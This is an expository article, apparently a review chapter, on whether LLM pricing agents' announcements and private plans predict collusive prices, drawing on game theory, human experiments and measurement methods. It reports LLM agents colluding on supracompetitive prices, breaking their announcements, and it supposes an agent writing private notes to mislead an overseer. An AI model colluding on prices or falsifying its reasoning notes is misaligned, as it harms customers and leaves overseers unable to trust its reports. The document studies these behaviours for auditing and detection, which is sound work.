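# Whether stated collusive intent among LLM agents predicts collusive action

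## Talk, agreement and collusion in repeated markets

Competitors collude when they hold back from competing with one another so they can share higher profits, usually at their customers' expense. Economists long studied collusion among human managers, and later among pricing software. The newest case is agents built on large language models (LLMs), programs that read instructions in ordinary language and reply in text. Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI pricing tools, according to the August 2026 revision of *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024).

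Unlike older pricing software, an LLM agent can write down what it is going to do, whether in a note to itself, in its reasoning before it sets a price, or in a message to a rival's agent. Economists call such a message cheap talk because it costs nothing to send, binds nobody and does not change the payoffs. Most empirical work on whether these statements of intent predict what the agents later charge starts from a small model of a market.

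### The repeated pricing game

Two sellers offer similar products. In each round, both choose a price at the same time, customers buy, and each seller learns its own profit and the other's price.

*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) models a market in which the seller with the lowest price makes all the sales, and sellers who tie split them equally. Two sellers who both charge 0.50 earn 0.25 each. If one drops its price to 0.49, it earns 0.49 and the other earns nothing.

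Many experiments with LLM sellers use a gentler rule, which they take from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. There the products differ a little, so a price cut wins over some of the rival's customers and leaves others where they were. Seller 1's share of the potential customers is

share₁ = exp((a − p₁)/μ) / [exp((a − p₁)/μ) + exp((a − p₂)/μ) + 1]

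where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, a is the quality of the products, μ measures how different they are in customers' eyes, and the 1 stands for the option of buying from neither. Calvano and colleagues set a at 2, μ at 0.25 and the cost of each unit at 1.

This market has two benchmark prices. At the Nash price, neither seller gains by changing its own price alone in a single round. The monopoly price maximizes the sellers' joint profit. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) gives a Nash price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.93. Any price above the Nash price, the competitive benchmark, is supracompetitive.

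With 100 potential customers, the formula gives two sellers about 33.7 each per round if both charge 1.93 and about 22.2 each if both charge 1.47, so both prefer the high price. But if one cuts to 1.70 while the other stays at 1.93, the cutter earns about 41.2 and the other only 21.8. The incentive to undercut disappears only at the Nash price of 1.47, where a seller who drops to 1.40 while the other stays at 1.47 earns 21.7, slightly less than before.

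Repeated rounds can make undercutting unprofitable. Cutting the price to 1.70 brings a one-time gain of a little over 7. If the rival responds by charging 1.47 from then on, the cutter can do no better than match that price, and it forgoes more than 11 in every later round. High prices can therefore last without a contract if the sellers care enough about future profit. Calvano and colleagues calculate that, when the punishment never ends, a seller must value next round's profit at about 40 percent or more of this round's.

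### Tacit and explicit collusion

Sellers collude explicitly when they tell each other what they will do and agree on it, and tacitly when they reach high prices only by watching and responding to each other's prices. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction for LLM sellers but call explicit collusion "overt". They count price signals as tacit, such as when a seller lowers its asking price by one cent in a stalled market to show that it would like to cooperate.

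Sellers can collude without communicating. In a study by Calvano and colleagues, simple pricing programs that learned by trial and error and could not exchange messages earned profits 70 to 90 percent of the way from the Nash level to the monopoly level. They also responded to a price cut by charging low prices for a while and then raising them again. Calvano and colleagues treat this response as the mark of collusion because, in their view, high prices without the threat of punishment may only mean that the sellers have failed to find more profitable ones.

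Messages matter to competition law because the law targets agreements. Harrington (2018), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, argued that pricing software which colludes without human intervention does not violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the US provision against agreements in restraint of trade. Brambilla (2025), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, describes a similar gap in Article 101 of the EU treaty. US prosecutors must still prove beyond reasonable doubt that competitors agreed, according to Mondaq's *Old Crime, New Code*, a summary of a Justice Department speech, and a message that proposes a price is an obvious place to look for such proof. Messages are also useful to auditors, who can read them as soon as an agent sends them, whereas a threat of punishment may never show in the prices if nobody undercuts.

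### The collusion index

Researchers need a common scale for how far a market has moved from competition. The usual one is

collusion index = (observed − Nash) / (monopoly − Nash)

so that 0 is the competitive outcome and 1 the monopoly outcome. With a Nash price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.93, an observed price of 1.70 gives 0.23 / 0.46, or 0.5.

Some papers, such as *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), put prices into the formula, while others follow Calvano and colleagues and use profits. The two versions can give different scores for the same outcome. When both sellers charge 1.70, they earn about 30.4 each, which is roughly 0.7 on the profit scale but 0.5 on the price scale, because profit rises quickly just above the Nash price and flattens out near the monopoly price. Above the monopoly price, a further increase can raise the price index while lowering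 the profit index. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) reports a small untrained model that had a price index of 13.1 but earned only about an eighth of the Nash profit, because its prices were too high to sell much.

The benchmarks also change with the number of sellers. In *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), the same demand model with three sellers has a Nash price of about 1.37 and a monopoly price of about 2.00. A price of 1.47, which is fully competitive with two sellers, scores about 0.16 with three.

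A more serious limitation is that two markets with the same profit index can work quite differently. Tran and Yu copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price for one round, and compared the rival's next price in the copy with its next price in the original. They used small models trained against different opponents and then paired with copies of themselves. Models trained against an opponent that matched their last price reached an index of 0.96 and did not react to the cut. Some of those trained against an opponent that undercut them also reached 0.96, but they matched the cut in full. Only the agents that matched the cut were enforcing anything, and they appeared in four of nine training runs. The index is therefore a poor guide to what keeps prices up. It is still a reasonable measure of executed collusion, in the sense of conduct that moves the outcome away from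 competition to the colluders' benefit, and it has the advantage of resting on actions alone.

### One round of an LLM agent's loop

An LLM keeps no memory between calls, so the software around it has to supply the context again each round. Designs vary, and many leave out the message, but a full round runs roughly as follows.

1. The software sends the LLM a prompt with its role, its goal and some facts about the market. Fish and colleagues, for instance, ask for the highest long-run profit and do not mention collusion.
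2. The prompt also carries the agent's memory and the market history. The template in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) lists up to 100 past rounds, with the agent's own price, sales and profit and the opponent's price in each.
3. The agent writes a private plan, which the other agents do not see. It might be "hold 1.93 this round and see whether the rival follows". The sellers of Agrawal and colleagues have a "strategy scratchpad" for this, which they can revise from round to round.
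4. The agent sends a message to the other sellers, if the experiment has a channel.
5. The agent names its price. This is the action.
6. The software works out sales and profits from all the prices and feeds the results into the next round's history.

Intent can therefore appear in the private plan, in the message, and in any reasoning the agent writes. The action is only the price that goes into the demand formula. If an agent writes "I will charge 1.93" but submits 1.70, its action is 1.70.

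Which actions a statement can predict depends on when the agent makes it. In the simple games that Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use in *When Agents Lie*, each agent writes a private plan every round, then makes a public announcement, and acts after seeing all the announcements. A researcher can therefore check each announcement against the action that follows it in the same round. In Agrawal and colleagues' market, a message reaches the other sellers only in the next round, so researchers have to look for any effect on them in that round. In the template from *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, the agent fills in its price first, then a rationale, then a strategy for future rounds. Because an LLM produces text in order, the rationale explains a price the agent has already written. The strategy can still count as a forecast, but only of later rounds.

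Shi and colleagues point out that a private plan is text the model generated and may not reflect the computation behind the action, so they describe their measure as self-reported premeditation. A plan could still predict an action well without showing what caused it.

### Three questions

With the loop laid out, it is easier to see that "does talk matter?" covers three different questions.

To test whether a statement predicts the speaker's own act, a researcher compares what each seller said with what the same seller then charged. A match alone is not enough, because a statement is informative only when it improves the forecast over the base rate and the seller's past record. If a seller has charged 1.93 for fifty rounds and truthfully announces 1.93 again, the announcement adds almost nothing to the forecast.

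The cleanest way to test whether one seller's message changes the other seller's price is to alter or remove the message and hold everything else fixed. This control is needed because the sellers' prices may move together simply because both sellers look at the same market history.

To test whether letting agents message each other raises prices, researchers need to compare prices in markets with and without messages, but they don't need to read what the agents wrote.

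Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, drew much the same distinctions for agents that learn to communicate from scratch. They used "positive signaling" for messages that depend statistically on what the speaker sees or does, and "positive listening" for messages that change what the receiver does. They considered the gain from adding a channel a useful but coarse indicator. When they trained pairs of agents on small two-player games with a message channel, the messages in some cases carried information about the speaker's next action but had no effect on the other agent. Someone who read those messages could have predicted the speaker's action, but would have been wrong to conclude that the agents were using them to coordinate.

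Agrawal and colleagues tested the effect of letting LLM sellers message each other. They ran ten trading sessions with messages and ten without, in a market whose competitive price was 90 dollars. The average trade price was 90.52 with messages and 87.71 without, but the 95 percent intervals overlap, so the difference is suggestive at best. The sellers' total profit was lower with messages, at about 451 against 613, again with overlapping intervals. Asking prices rose more clearly than trade prices did. These averages do not show whether an individual seller kept to what it had written, or whether the others changed their prices because of it.

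In one game used by Shi and colleagues, agents' statements were poor predictors of their actions, yet the group did well. Five diners split a bill equally, and each chooses a cheap or an expensive meal. The expensive meal is the Nash choice, but everyone gets a payoff of 2 if all five order it and 3 if all five order the cheap one. Groups of Meta's Llama-4-Maverick agents almost always announced EXPENSIVE and then played CHEAP, earning 2.99 on average. They broke their announcements in 98.4 percent of cases, so taking the announcements literally would have given the wrong forecast nearly every time. Reversing them would have worked but added little, because the announcements hardly varied and the agents' past orders would have supported the same forecast. Every group in the study had the announcement stage, so the results don't show whether the diners would have cooperated just as well without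 it.

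## When a non-binding announcement should be believed

The diners could announce one meal and order another without penalty, just as a seller could announce a high price and then charge a lower one. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues that a rational listener need not ignore such messages. Talk has no direct effect on payoffs, but people act on what they hear, and a misinformed listener may do something that also hurts the speaker. A speaker who would suffer from the listener's mistake has a reason to tell the truth.

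### Shared interests and babbling

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model of non-binding messages. A sender with private information sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects both. In equilibrium, where each side does the best it can given what the other does, the sender reports only the range in which its information lies. Under some further assumptions, the messages are more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer.

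Farrell and Rabin explain the result with a job applicant, Sally, whose employer sets her pay and workload by how able it thinks she is. Sally would like the employer to overestimate her ability by an amount b, which would raise her pay without giving her a job she cannot handle. Suppose her ability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and b is 0.1. Sally cannot credibly state her exact ability, because she would add 0.1 to the truth, the employer would subtract it, and she would then add more.

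Two vague claims can be credible, though. Suppose Sally says "low" if her ability is below 0.3 and "high" if it is above. The employer's best estimates are then 0.15 and 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. If her ability is exactly 0.3, she would like an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so she doesn't care which word she uses. She prefers "low" if she is less able than that and "high" if she is more able, so she has no reason to lie. The dividing line is at 0.5 − 2b. Once b reaches 0.25, the "low" range disappears and the employer learns nothing.

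The same game also has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the employer ignores Sally and she, knowing this, says whatever she likes. Farrell and Rabin note that a babbling equilibrium always exists, even when both sides want the same thing. They consider it absurd among people who share a language, because real listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. But they offer this as an observation about people, and it does not follow from the assumption of rationality. Incentives limit how much a listener can learn from a message, but they do not guarantee that the listener learns anything.

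### Self-committing and self-signalling statements

Sally's ability is a fact, whereas a seller's next price is a choice the seller has yet to make. An announcement about it can change the speaker's own incentives, because it changes what the speaker expects the listener to do. Farrell and Rabin therefore put two tests to any statement of intent:

- A statement is self-committing if the speaker, expecting the listener to believe it, then wants to carry it out.
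- A statement is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

If two friends want to eat together and one says "I'm off to Eatery 2", the statement passes both tests. The speaker wants to go there if her friend is going, and she doesn't want to send him there if she is going somewhere else.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate is not credible. Farrell and Rabin describe two partners who each earn 7 if both work hard and 6 if both slack. If only one works hard, that partner earns 5 and the other earns 8. Each partner earns more by slacking, whatever the other does, so a partner who promises to work hard has no reason to keep the promise but still has reason to want the other to believe it.

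The difficult case is a statement that is self-committing but not self-signalling. Aumann described it in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), and Farrell and Rabin retell it as a stag hunt. Two hunters earn 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 8. "I will hunt stag" is self-committing because a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag earns 9 by doing the same and only 8 by hunting rabbits. It is not self-signalling because a hunter who has decided on rabbits also wants the other to believe it, since she then earns 8 instead of 7. Both kinds of hunter will say "stag", so Aumann concluded that neither hunter learns anything from their agreement about what the other will do.

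A seller who plans to undercut also gains from being believed. In the pricing game with a Nash price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.93, suppose one seller announces 1.93, and its rival charges 1.93 if it believes the announcement and 1.47 if it does not. A seller who charges the announced 1.93 earns about 33.7 if believed and 11.5 if not. A seller who charges 1.70 instead earns about 41.2 if believed and 18.4 if not. Being believed adds about 22 to the honest seller's profit and nearly 23 to the undercutter's, so the undercutter has, if anything, slightly more reason to make the announcement.

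Farrell and Rabin make the same point about two firms that have been competing for some time, one of which proposes that both cut their output. They add in a footnote that the proposal would be self-signalling if the punishment for cheating left the cheating firm sufficiently worse off than if the firms had never tried to collude. In the pricing game, a firm that cheats gains about 19 over the Nash profit in one round. If it values the next round's profit at 90 percent of this round's, a permanent punishment that held its profit a little more than 2 per round below the Nash level would cancel that gain. A firm planning to cheat would then prefer that its rival not believe its announcement. Simply returning to the Nash price does not have this effect, because the cheating firm is no worse off than if it had never made the offer.

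### When keeping a high price pays

Whether "I will price high" is at least self-committing depends on how much the seller cares about later rounds. Let C be a seller's profit per round when everyone colludes, D its profit in the round in which it undercuts, and N its profit at the Nash price. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a seller puts on next round's profit relative to this round's. If the others answer any cut by charging the Nash price from then on, the two courses are worth

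keep the high price: C + δC + δ²C + … = C / (1 − δ)

undercut now: D + δN + δ²N + … = D + δN / (1 − δ)

Keeping the high price is at least as good when C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δN, which rearranges to

δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N)

The numerator is what the seller gains by cheating once, and the denominator is that gain plus what the seller loses in each later round. In the pricing game above, the most profitable price cut from 1.93 is to about 1.67, which earns 41.3. The threshold is therefore (41.3 − 33.7) / (41.3 − 22.2), or about 0.40, the 40 percent that Calvano and colleagues calculated.

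The formula becomes very simple when n sellers offer an identical good at the same cost and the cheapest takes the whole market. If the industry earns Π at the agreed price, each colluding seller gets Π/n. A seller who undercuts by a hair gets almost all of Π, and at the Nash price everyone earns nothing. The condition becomes

δ ≥ (Π − Π/n) / Π = 1 − 1/n

so two sellers need a discount factor of at least 1/2, three need 2/3 and five need 4/5. With more sellers, each has a smaller share to protect and the same market to grab.

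This derivation does not include messages. Fonseca and Normann (2012) observe in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* that the incentives to keep a collusive agreement are the same with and without communication, because nobody can enforce it. Sellers who are too impatient to collude without communicating are therefore also too impatient to keep a promise to collude.

A known last round removes the incentive to keep a collusive promise. Suppose two sellers know that round 100 is the last. Nobody can punish a price cut in round 100, so both will charge the Nash price there whatever they have promised. Their behaviour in round 99 has no effect on round 100, so they have no reason to keep prices high in round 99 either, and the same reasoning carries back to round 1. The argument assumes that each seller can reason all the way back and expects the others to do the same, and that the final round has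 only one equilibrium. If it has two, and one is worse for the sellers, they can use the worse one to punish an earlier price cut.

Experimenters often end the game at random so that players don't know which round will be the last. The fixed probability of another round then serves as δ.

### What talk can still do

The condition determines when collusion is possible, but not whether sellers will collude or at what price. With identical goods, the threshold 1 − 1/n is the same for every agreed price above cost, so two patient sellers could settle on 0.50 or 0.30. They could also keep competing, since charging the Nash price in every round is an equilibrium too. A seller who raises its price alone loses customers while it waits to see whether the other follows. A message such as "let's both charge 0.50 from the next round" lets them choose a price without that loss. *Communication and Market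 Sharing*, an experimental study of information exchange between firms, describes this as how cheap talk can enhance collusion, although theorists still debate its effect in markets with few sellers.

Talk has another use when sellers cannot see each other's prices. A seller whose sales drop may be facing a secret price cut or a bad month. If it punishes its rivals after every bad month, collusion breaks down even though nobody cheated. In *Frequency of Interaction, Communication and Collusion*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo cite theoretical work in which sellers who can react quickly to such noisy signals punish too soon, which makes collusion impossible in many settings.

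*On Communication and Collusion* (Awaya and Krishna, 2016) shows how messages can help sellers collude when they see neither their rivals' prices nor their rivals' sales. In the model, sellers' sales tend to move together as long as they charge similar prices, and the sellers exchange unverifiable reports of what they have sold. A seller that secretly cuts its price can predict its rival's sales less accurately, so their reports stop matching. Under certain conditions, these reports let the sellers earn close to the monopoly profit, which no equilibrium without communication achieves. The reports are about past sales rather than future prices, and sellers don't need them when the software shows every agent its rival's last price, as in the pricing game above.

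### Do people behave as the theory implies?

Farrell and Rabin accepted Aumann's logic but suspected that talk would still help a good deal in getting both hunters to hunt the stag. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested this with students in Barcelona. One player in each pair marked a slip of paper to show whether they intended to play A, the safe choice, or B, the choice that pays best if both make it. The other player read the slip before choosing. Each session ran for ten rounds, with new random pairs each round.

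In one version of the game, both players earned 90 if both chose B and 70 if both chose A. If they chose differently, the A player earned 80 and the B player 10. A player who chose A therefore earned more if the other chose B, as Aumann's argument requires. Charness also ran the game without slips, and with senders fixing their own choice before writing the slip rather than after. He also ran a prisoner's dilemma in which B was the cooperative choice.

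The table gives the main results. Charness's counts also show what senders did after announcing A, which is needed to tell whether the announcement was informative.

| Condition | Senders who announced B | Played B after announcing B | Played B after announcing A | Pairs in which both played B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, slip before choice | 95% | 94% | 4 of 15 | 86% |
| Stag hunt, choice before slip | 82% | 57% | 1 of 33 | 38% |
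| Stag hunt, no slips | – | – | – | 16% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, slip before choice | 79% | 10% | 2 of 19 | 2% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, senders cooperated about one time in ten whether or not they had promised to, so the promise carried no information. In the stag hunt, contrary to Aumann's prediction, senders nearly always announced B and played it, and receivers followed them. Without announcements, only 16 percent of pairs reached the better outcome.

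Announcements were much less reliable when senders had already chosen, though the payoffs were the same. Farrell had predicted this in 1988, arguing that Aumann's criticism is compelling when the speaker decides before speaking. An announcement of B was still informative in that condition, because almost nobody who announced A had chosen B. The groups also differed widely. In one group of six players, the sender announced B in every pair and both players chose it, for 60 choices of B out of 60. In another group, senders and receivers together chose B only 3 times out of 46 when the sender announced it.

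Other experimenters found more support for Aumann. Clark, Kay and Sefton, in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self Enforcing?* (2001), had both players send messages. According to Charness, who reports figures from an earlier version of the paper, players announced B 81 percent of the time but played it only 42 percent of the time. Without messages, they played it 19 percent of the time. When both players had announced B, they chose it half the time. In a similar game, a player who chose A earned the same whatever the other did, and so had nothing to gain by lying. In that game, players chose B 96 percent of the time when both had announced it.

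Charness then tested their payoffs using his one-way paper slips, and 84 percent of pairs reached the better outcome. He could not say whether the paper slips, the single speaker or the students explained the difference. Aumann's objection therefore seems to describe a real weakness in such agreements, but how much it matters depends on details that don't change the payoffs.

*Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compared letting a partner send messages with showing people what the partner did in the previous round, in experiments on the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and the game of chicken. Messages worked better when the structure of the game made them credible. Otherwise, past actions worked better.

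### Talk among human sellers

Unlike these games, Fonseca and Normann's experiment was a market. Two, four, six or eight students sold an identical good to 300 simulated customers, who would pay up to 100 and all bought from the cheapest seller. Each half of the experiment lasted at least 20 rounds, after which there was a 5/6 chance of another round each time. In the rounds with communication, the sellers in a market could type messages to each other for one minute before setting prices.

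The thresholds for two, four, six and eight sellers are 1/2, 3/4, 5/6 and 7/8. With a continuation chance of 5/6, collusion should have been just possible with six sellers and impossible with eight. But Fonseca and Normann found higher profits with talk for every number of sellers. Either the students did not calculate as the theory assumes, or the chat gave them reasons beyond the payoffs to keep their word.

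Smaller groups of sellers colluded more easily both with and without talk, but the extra profit from talking was largest in medium-sized groups. Fonseca, Li and Normann later argued in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (2018) that sellers might not bother to form a cartel in the markets where collusion is easiest, because they often earn high profits there without one.

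Groups that had talked kept colluding after the experimenters switched the chat off. Most groups had played the silent half first, so practice could have explained what looked like an effect of talk. Fonseca and Normann therefore ran the reverse order and a version with no talk in either half, though only with four sellers. The lasting effect matters for anyone who studies messages round by round, because an agreement made in one round can govern prices long after the last message.

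What the sellers say also matters. In *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, Cooper and Kühn (2014) used a two-period game in which two sellers each chose a low, medium or high price. In the first period, each earned 60 if both priced high, but a seller who switched to medium while the other stayed high earned 114. In the second period, each earned 120 if both priced high, 90 if both chose medium and 30 if both chose low, and all three outcomes were equilibria.

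The sellers could sustain collusion even though everyone knew which period was the last, because they could make their second-period play depend on the first. A threat to play low after cheating is a deterrent, since the cheat would gain 54 but lose 120 − 30 = 90. Under a threat to play medium, the cheat would lose only 30 and still come out ahead. "Let's both price high" is therefore credible in this game only if it comes with a harsh enough threat.

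In Cooper and Kühn's experiment, players met new partners for each game. Without communication, first-period collusion quickly collapsed. When players could state only their intended first-period price, collusion rose and then collapsed. It also collapsed when players could choose a punishment from a fixed menu, because the punishments they chose were too mild. With free chat before the game, collusion rose, declined and then recovered to its initial high level.

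Cooper and Kühn then compared what players wrote in the chat with whether they cheated on agreements to price high. They estimate that sending a credible threat lowered a player's own probability of cheating by 40 percent and that receiving one lowered it by 26 percent. Sending a promise to be trustworthy lowered the sender's probability by 19 percent, but receiving one had no comparable effect. A promise therefore helped predict its sender's behavior. But the players chose what to write, so some of these differences may reflect which players make threats and promises rather than the effects of the messages.

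Also contrary to the theory, collusion was highest and most stable when players could talk again between the two periods. In theory, a second chat should destroy collusion, because a cheat can argue that both players would do better to forget the cheating and price high, and anyone who foresees this will not take the original threat seriously. Players did try to talk their way out of punishments, sometimes successfully, but those who had been cheated also used the chat to reproach the cheats. Cooper and Kühn believe that these reproaches were an effective punishment at little loss to the punisher. They would presumably have less effect on a speaker who does not mind reproach.

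### Predictions for talking agents

The theory applies to any agent that pursues its payoff, human or not, but it does not settle what agents built on language models will do, as Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) point out in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*. They let four small open-weight models exchange one-sentence messages before each round of four games. Messages raised the share of rounds in which both agents cooperated by 26 to 30 percentage points in every game. One of the games was Harmony, where cooperating is the better choice whatever the other agent does, so a rational player would not need a message. Some of the effect may therefore come from having the text in the prompt rather than from any judgement about whether the message is credible.

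With that reservation, the theory makes several predictions that experiments can check. Honest and dishonest sellers both gain from announcing a high price, so such announcements should be common, and a listener should learn little from them about who will undercut. They should be least reliable in a game with a single round or a known last round, and more reliable where future profits are large enough to satisfy the discount-factor condition. An announcement that includes a punishment harsh enough to make cheating unprofitable should be a better sign of collusion than a bare promise. Talk should raise prices less in markets where sellers already collude without it.

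Charness's reversed order suggests that an agent's announcement should be less reliable if it settles on a price before writing the announcement, as the students did when they chose before filling in the slip, than if it announces before deciding. Shi and colleagues' agents may be closer to the first case, because they write a private plan before they announce anything.

Aumann's objection does not apply to private plans, because an agent cannot mislead a rival with a note that no rival will see. An agent's private plans should therefore predict its prices better than its announcements do. This is less likely to hold if the agent expects an overseer to read the notes, because it might then write them to mislead the overseer.

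## How to test whether statements predict actions

Testing whether statements predict actions requires records of what the same agents stated and what they did. The simplest analysis sorts every agent-round, meaning one seller in one round, by whether the seller stated that it would price high and whether it then did. The researcher has to define "high" in advance, for instance as a collusion index above 0.5. The same calculation works whether the statement is an announcement or a private plan.

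### Follow-through and the base rate

The follow-through rate is the share of collusive statements after which the seller priced high. This rate alone cannot show whether the statements predict pricing. The table describes two invented markets, each with 1,000 agent-rounds and 800 collusive statements.

| | Market 1 | Market 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High price after a collusive statement | 720 of 800 (90%) | 720 of 800 (90%) |
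| High price without one | 170 of 200 (85%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Difference | 5 points | 80 points |
| High price overall | 89% | 74% |
| Phi coefficient | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| Mutual information | 0.003 bits | 0.36 bits |

In both markets, sellers who say they will price high do so 90 percent of the time. In Market 1, they price high almost as often when they have stated nothing, so a high price is the more likely outcome either way. Always forecasting a high price there is right 89 percent of the time, and reading the statements would not change any forecast. In Market 2, always forecasting a high price is right 74 percent of the time, and reading the statements raises that to 90 percent.

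Testing whether collusive statements predict collusive actions requires some rounds without a collusive statement. In Shi and colleagues' games, every agent announces something in every round, so the researcher has to compare how agents act when they announce one action with how they act when they announce another. The researcher can't make this comparison if all the agents announce the same thing.

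### Phi and mutual information

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Let a and b be the numbers of high and low prices after a collusive statement, and c and d the same numbers without one. Then

phi = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

The phi coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when statements and prices are unrelated. For Market 1, the numerator is 720 × 30 − 80 × 170 = 8,000 and the denominator is about 125,200, which gives 0.06. For Market 2, the numerator is 128,000 and the denominator is about 175,500, which gives 0.73.

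Mutual information measures how much a statement reduces uncertainty about the action. With s for the statement and a now for the action, it is

I(S; A) = Σ p(s, a) log₂ [ p(s, a) / (p(s) p(a)) ]

where the sum runs over every combination of statement and action. Each term compares how often a combination occurs with how often it would occur if the two were unrelated. In Market 2, a collusive statement and a high price occur together in 72 percent of agent-rounds, against 0.80 × 0.74 = 59.2 percent if they were unrelated. That term comes to 0.20 bits, and all four together come to 0.36.

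The total can be read as the fall in uncertainty about the price after reading the statement. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty. Reading the statement lowers the uncertainty from 0.83 bits to 0.47 in Market 2, but only from 0.500 to 0.497 in Market 1.

Lowe and colleagues discuss mutual information under the name "speaker consistency". Unlike phi, it also works when there are several kinds of message or several price bands, but it ignores direction. If the sellers in Market 2 did the opposite of what they stated, phi would be −0.73 but the mutual information would still be 0.36 bits, because a seller that reliably lies is as predictable as one that is reliably honest. It therefore makes sense to report both measures.

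*Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* (2023) notes that mutual information cannot exceed the uncertainty of the messages or of the actions, whichever is smaller, and that dividing by this limit makes different settings comparable. Mutual information is under 1 percent of the limit in Market 1 and about 50 percent in Market 2.

### High prices already under way

Even the 0.36 bits in Market 2 could be no help to a forecaster who already knows past prices. Suppose every seller there repeats its last price, and usually writes "keep the price high" when that price was high. The counts in the table could be the same, but the last price alone would predict the next one without error.

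LLM sellers show some of this inertia. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, summarizing Fish and colleagues, reports that the agents' prices are sticky over time and increase with competitors' previous prices.

The past record can also contain patterns that a simple average misses. When Lorè and colleagues ran their games without messages, Qwen 2.5 7B switched action at every opportunity in 91.5 percent of its histories. Such an agent cooperates exactly half the time, so its next move can be predicted from its last move but not from its base rate. If it had announced each move truthfully, the announcements would have scored a full bit of mutual information, even though an attentive observer could already have predicted the moves without them.

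Past play can also affect both what a seller writes and what it charges. After a rival cuts its price, a seller may write that it will retaliate and then lower its own price. Tran and Yu calculate that in the standard pricing game, even a seller that only maximizes its current profit lowers its price by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit of a rival's cut. A lower price after a threat is therefore weak evidence that the seller was carrying out the threat.

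The usual remedy is to control for earlier prices, for example with a regression such as

log-odds of a high price in round t = α + β · statement(t) + γ · own price(t − 1) + δ · rival's price(t − 1)

β measures how much the statement adds to the prediction of the action for sellers with the same recent prices. Conditional mutual information is the counterpart in bits. It equals the uncertainty about the action given the history, minus the uncertainty given both the history and the statement.

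One lagged price may not be enough, since an agent may see many past rounds in its prompt. How well a statement predicts action may also depend on what just happened. Lorè and colleagues gave agents either a message about mutual benefit or a self-interested one, after the partner had either cooperated or defected. For Gemma 2 9B, changing the message shifted the expected switching rate by about 12 points in one direction after cooperation and about 24 points in the opposite direction after defection. A single β for all histories would average out much of that difference.

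Controlling for the previous price can also remove some of the statement's effect. If two sellers agree on a price in round 1 and keep to it for fifty rounds, the regression attributes each later price to the one before it, though the agreement may have produced them all. It is better to look for a statement's effect in the opening rounds, and in rounds where a price changes, than in a long run of identical prices.

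### Copies of one model and the order of speaking

When the same model plays both sellers, its copies tend to react alike to the same history, so one seller's message can predict the other's price even if the other ignores it. Copies matched each other even in Lorè and colleagues' games without messages. In Harmony, the game in which cooperating is always the better choice, both copies of Qwen alternated throughout in 591 of 600 pairs. In 73 percent of those pairs, the two copies made the same move in every round.

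Pairing different models weakens this confound, but it also changes the market. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports that matched pairs of patient agents held prices above the competitive level, and that making the agents differ weakened the collusion. A drop in coordination after mixing models therefore doesn't show that the agents had been coordinating through their messages.

When agents speak in turn, the second message may largely repeat the first. If one seller proposes 1.93 and the other reads this before writing "agreed", counting both messages as separate evidence overstates what the researcher knows. Lorè and colleagues avoid this by having both agents write from the history up to the previous round. The software holds the first finished message until the other is ready, then reveals both together.

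Each agent reads the other's announcement before it acts, so a seller might sincerely announce a price of 1.93, see its rival announce 1.47, and change its mind. The researcher would record a broken announcement, although the seller did plan to charge 1.93 when it announced that price. Controlling for the rival's announcement helps separate this case from a promise the seller never meant to keep.

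In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), the experimenters assign every agent an announcement, show each agent all the announcements, and record whether it then deviates from its own. This isolates the decision to deviate, but it cannot show whether statements that agents write themselves are informative, because an assigned announcement reveals nothing about the agent's plans. The paper argues that models which break assigned promises would probably break their own as well. That seems uncertain, since an agent that writes its own announcement can choose one it intends to carry out.

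### Changing the message

None of these controls fully answers whether a message changes what the listener does, so the researcher has to experiment on the message itself.

Lowe and colleagues found that messages can be statistically linked to the speaker's own actions even when they cannot influence the other agent. In one version of their experiment, on games with two actions, they replaced every message with a random one before the other agent saw it. The mutual information between the speaker's original messages and its actions was still 0.198, against 0.202 with the channel working normally. The link was a by-product of using the same network layers to produce both the message and the action. When the two had separate networks, the mutual information fell to 0.028. An LLM agent also uses one network for its messages and its prices, so a similar by-product is possible, though Lowe and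 colleagues studied much smaller networks that learned from scratch.

The simplest alteration is to delete the message. Lowe and colleagues warn against relying on deletion, because neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar inputs and may play worse without the message even if it contained nothing useful. Substituting a message from another session keeps the format the same, and substituting unrelated text tests whether the words matter. Lorè and colleagues also changed the label on the text, so that an agent saw its own words attributed to its partner, or its partner's words attributed to itself.

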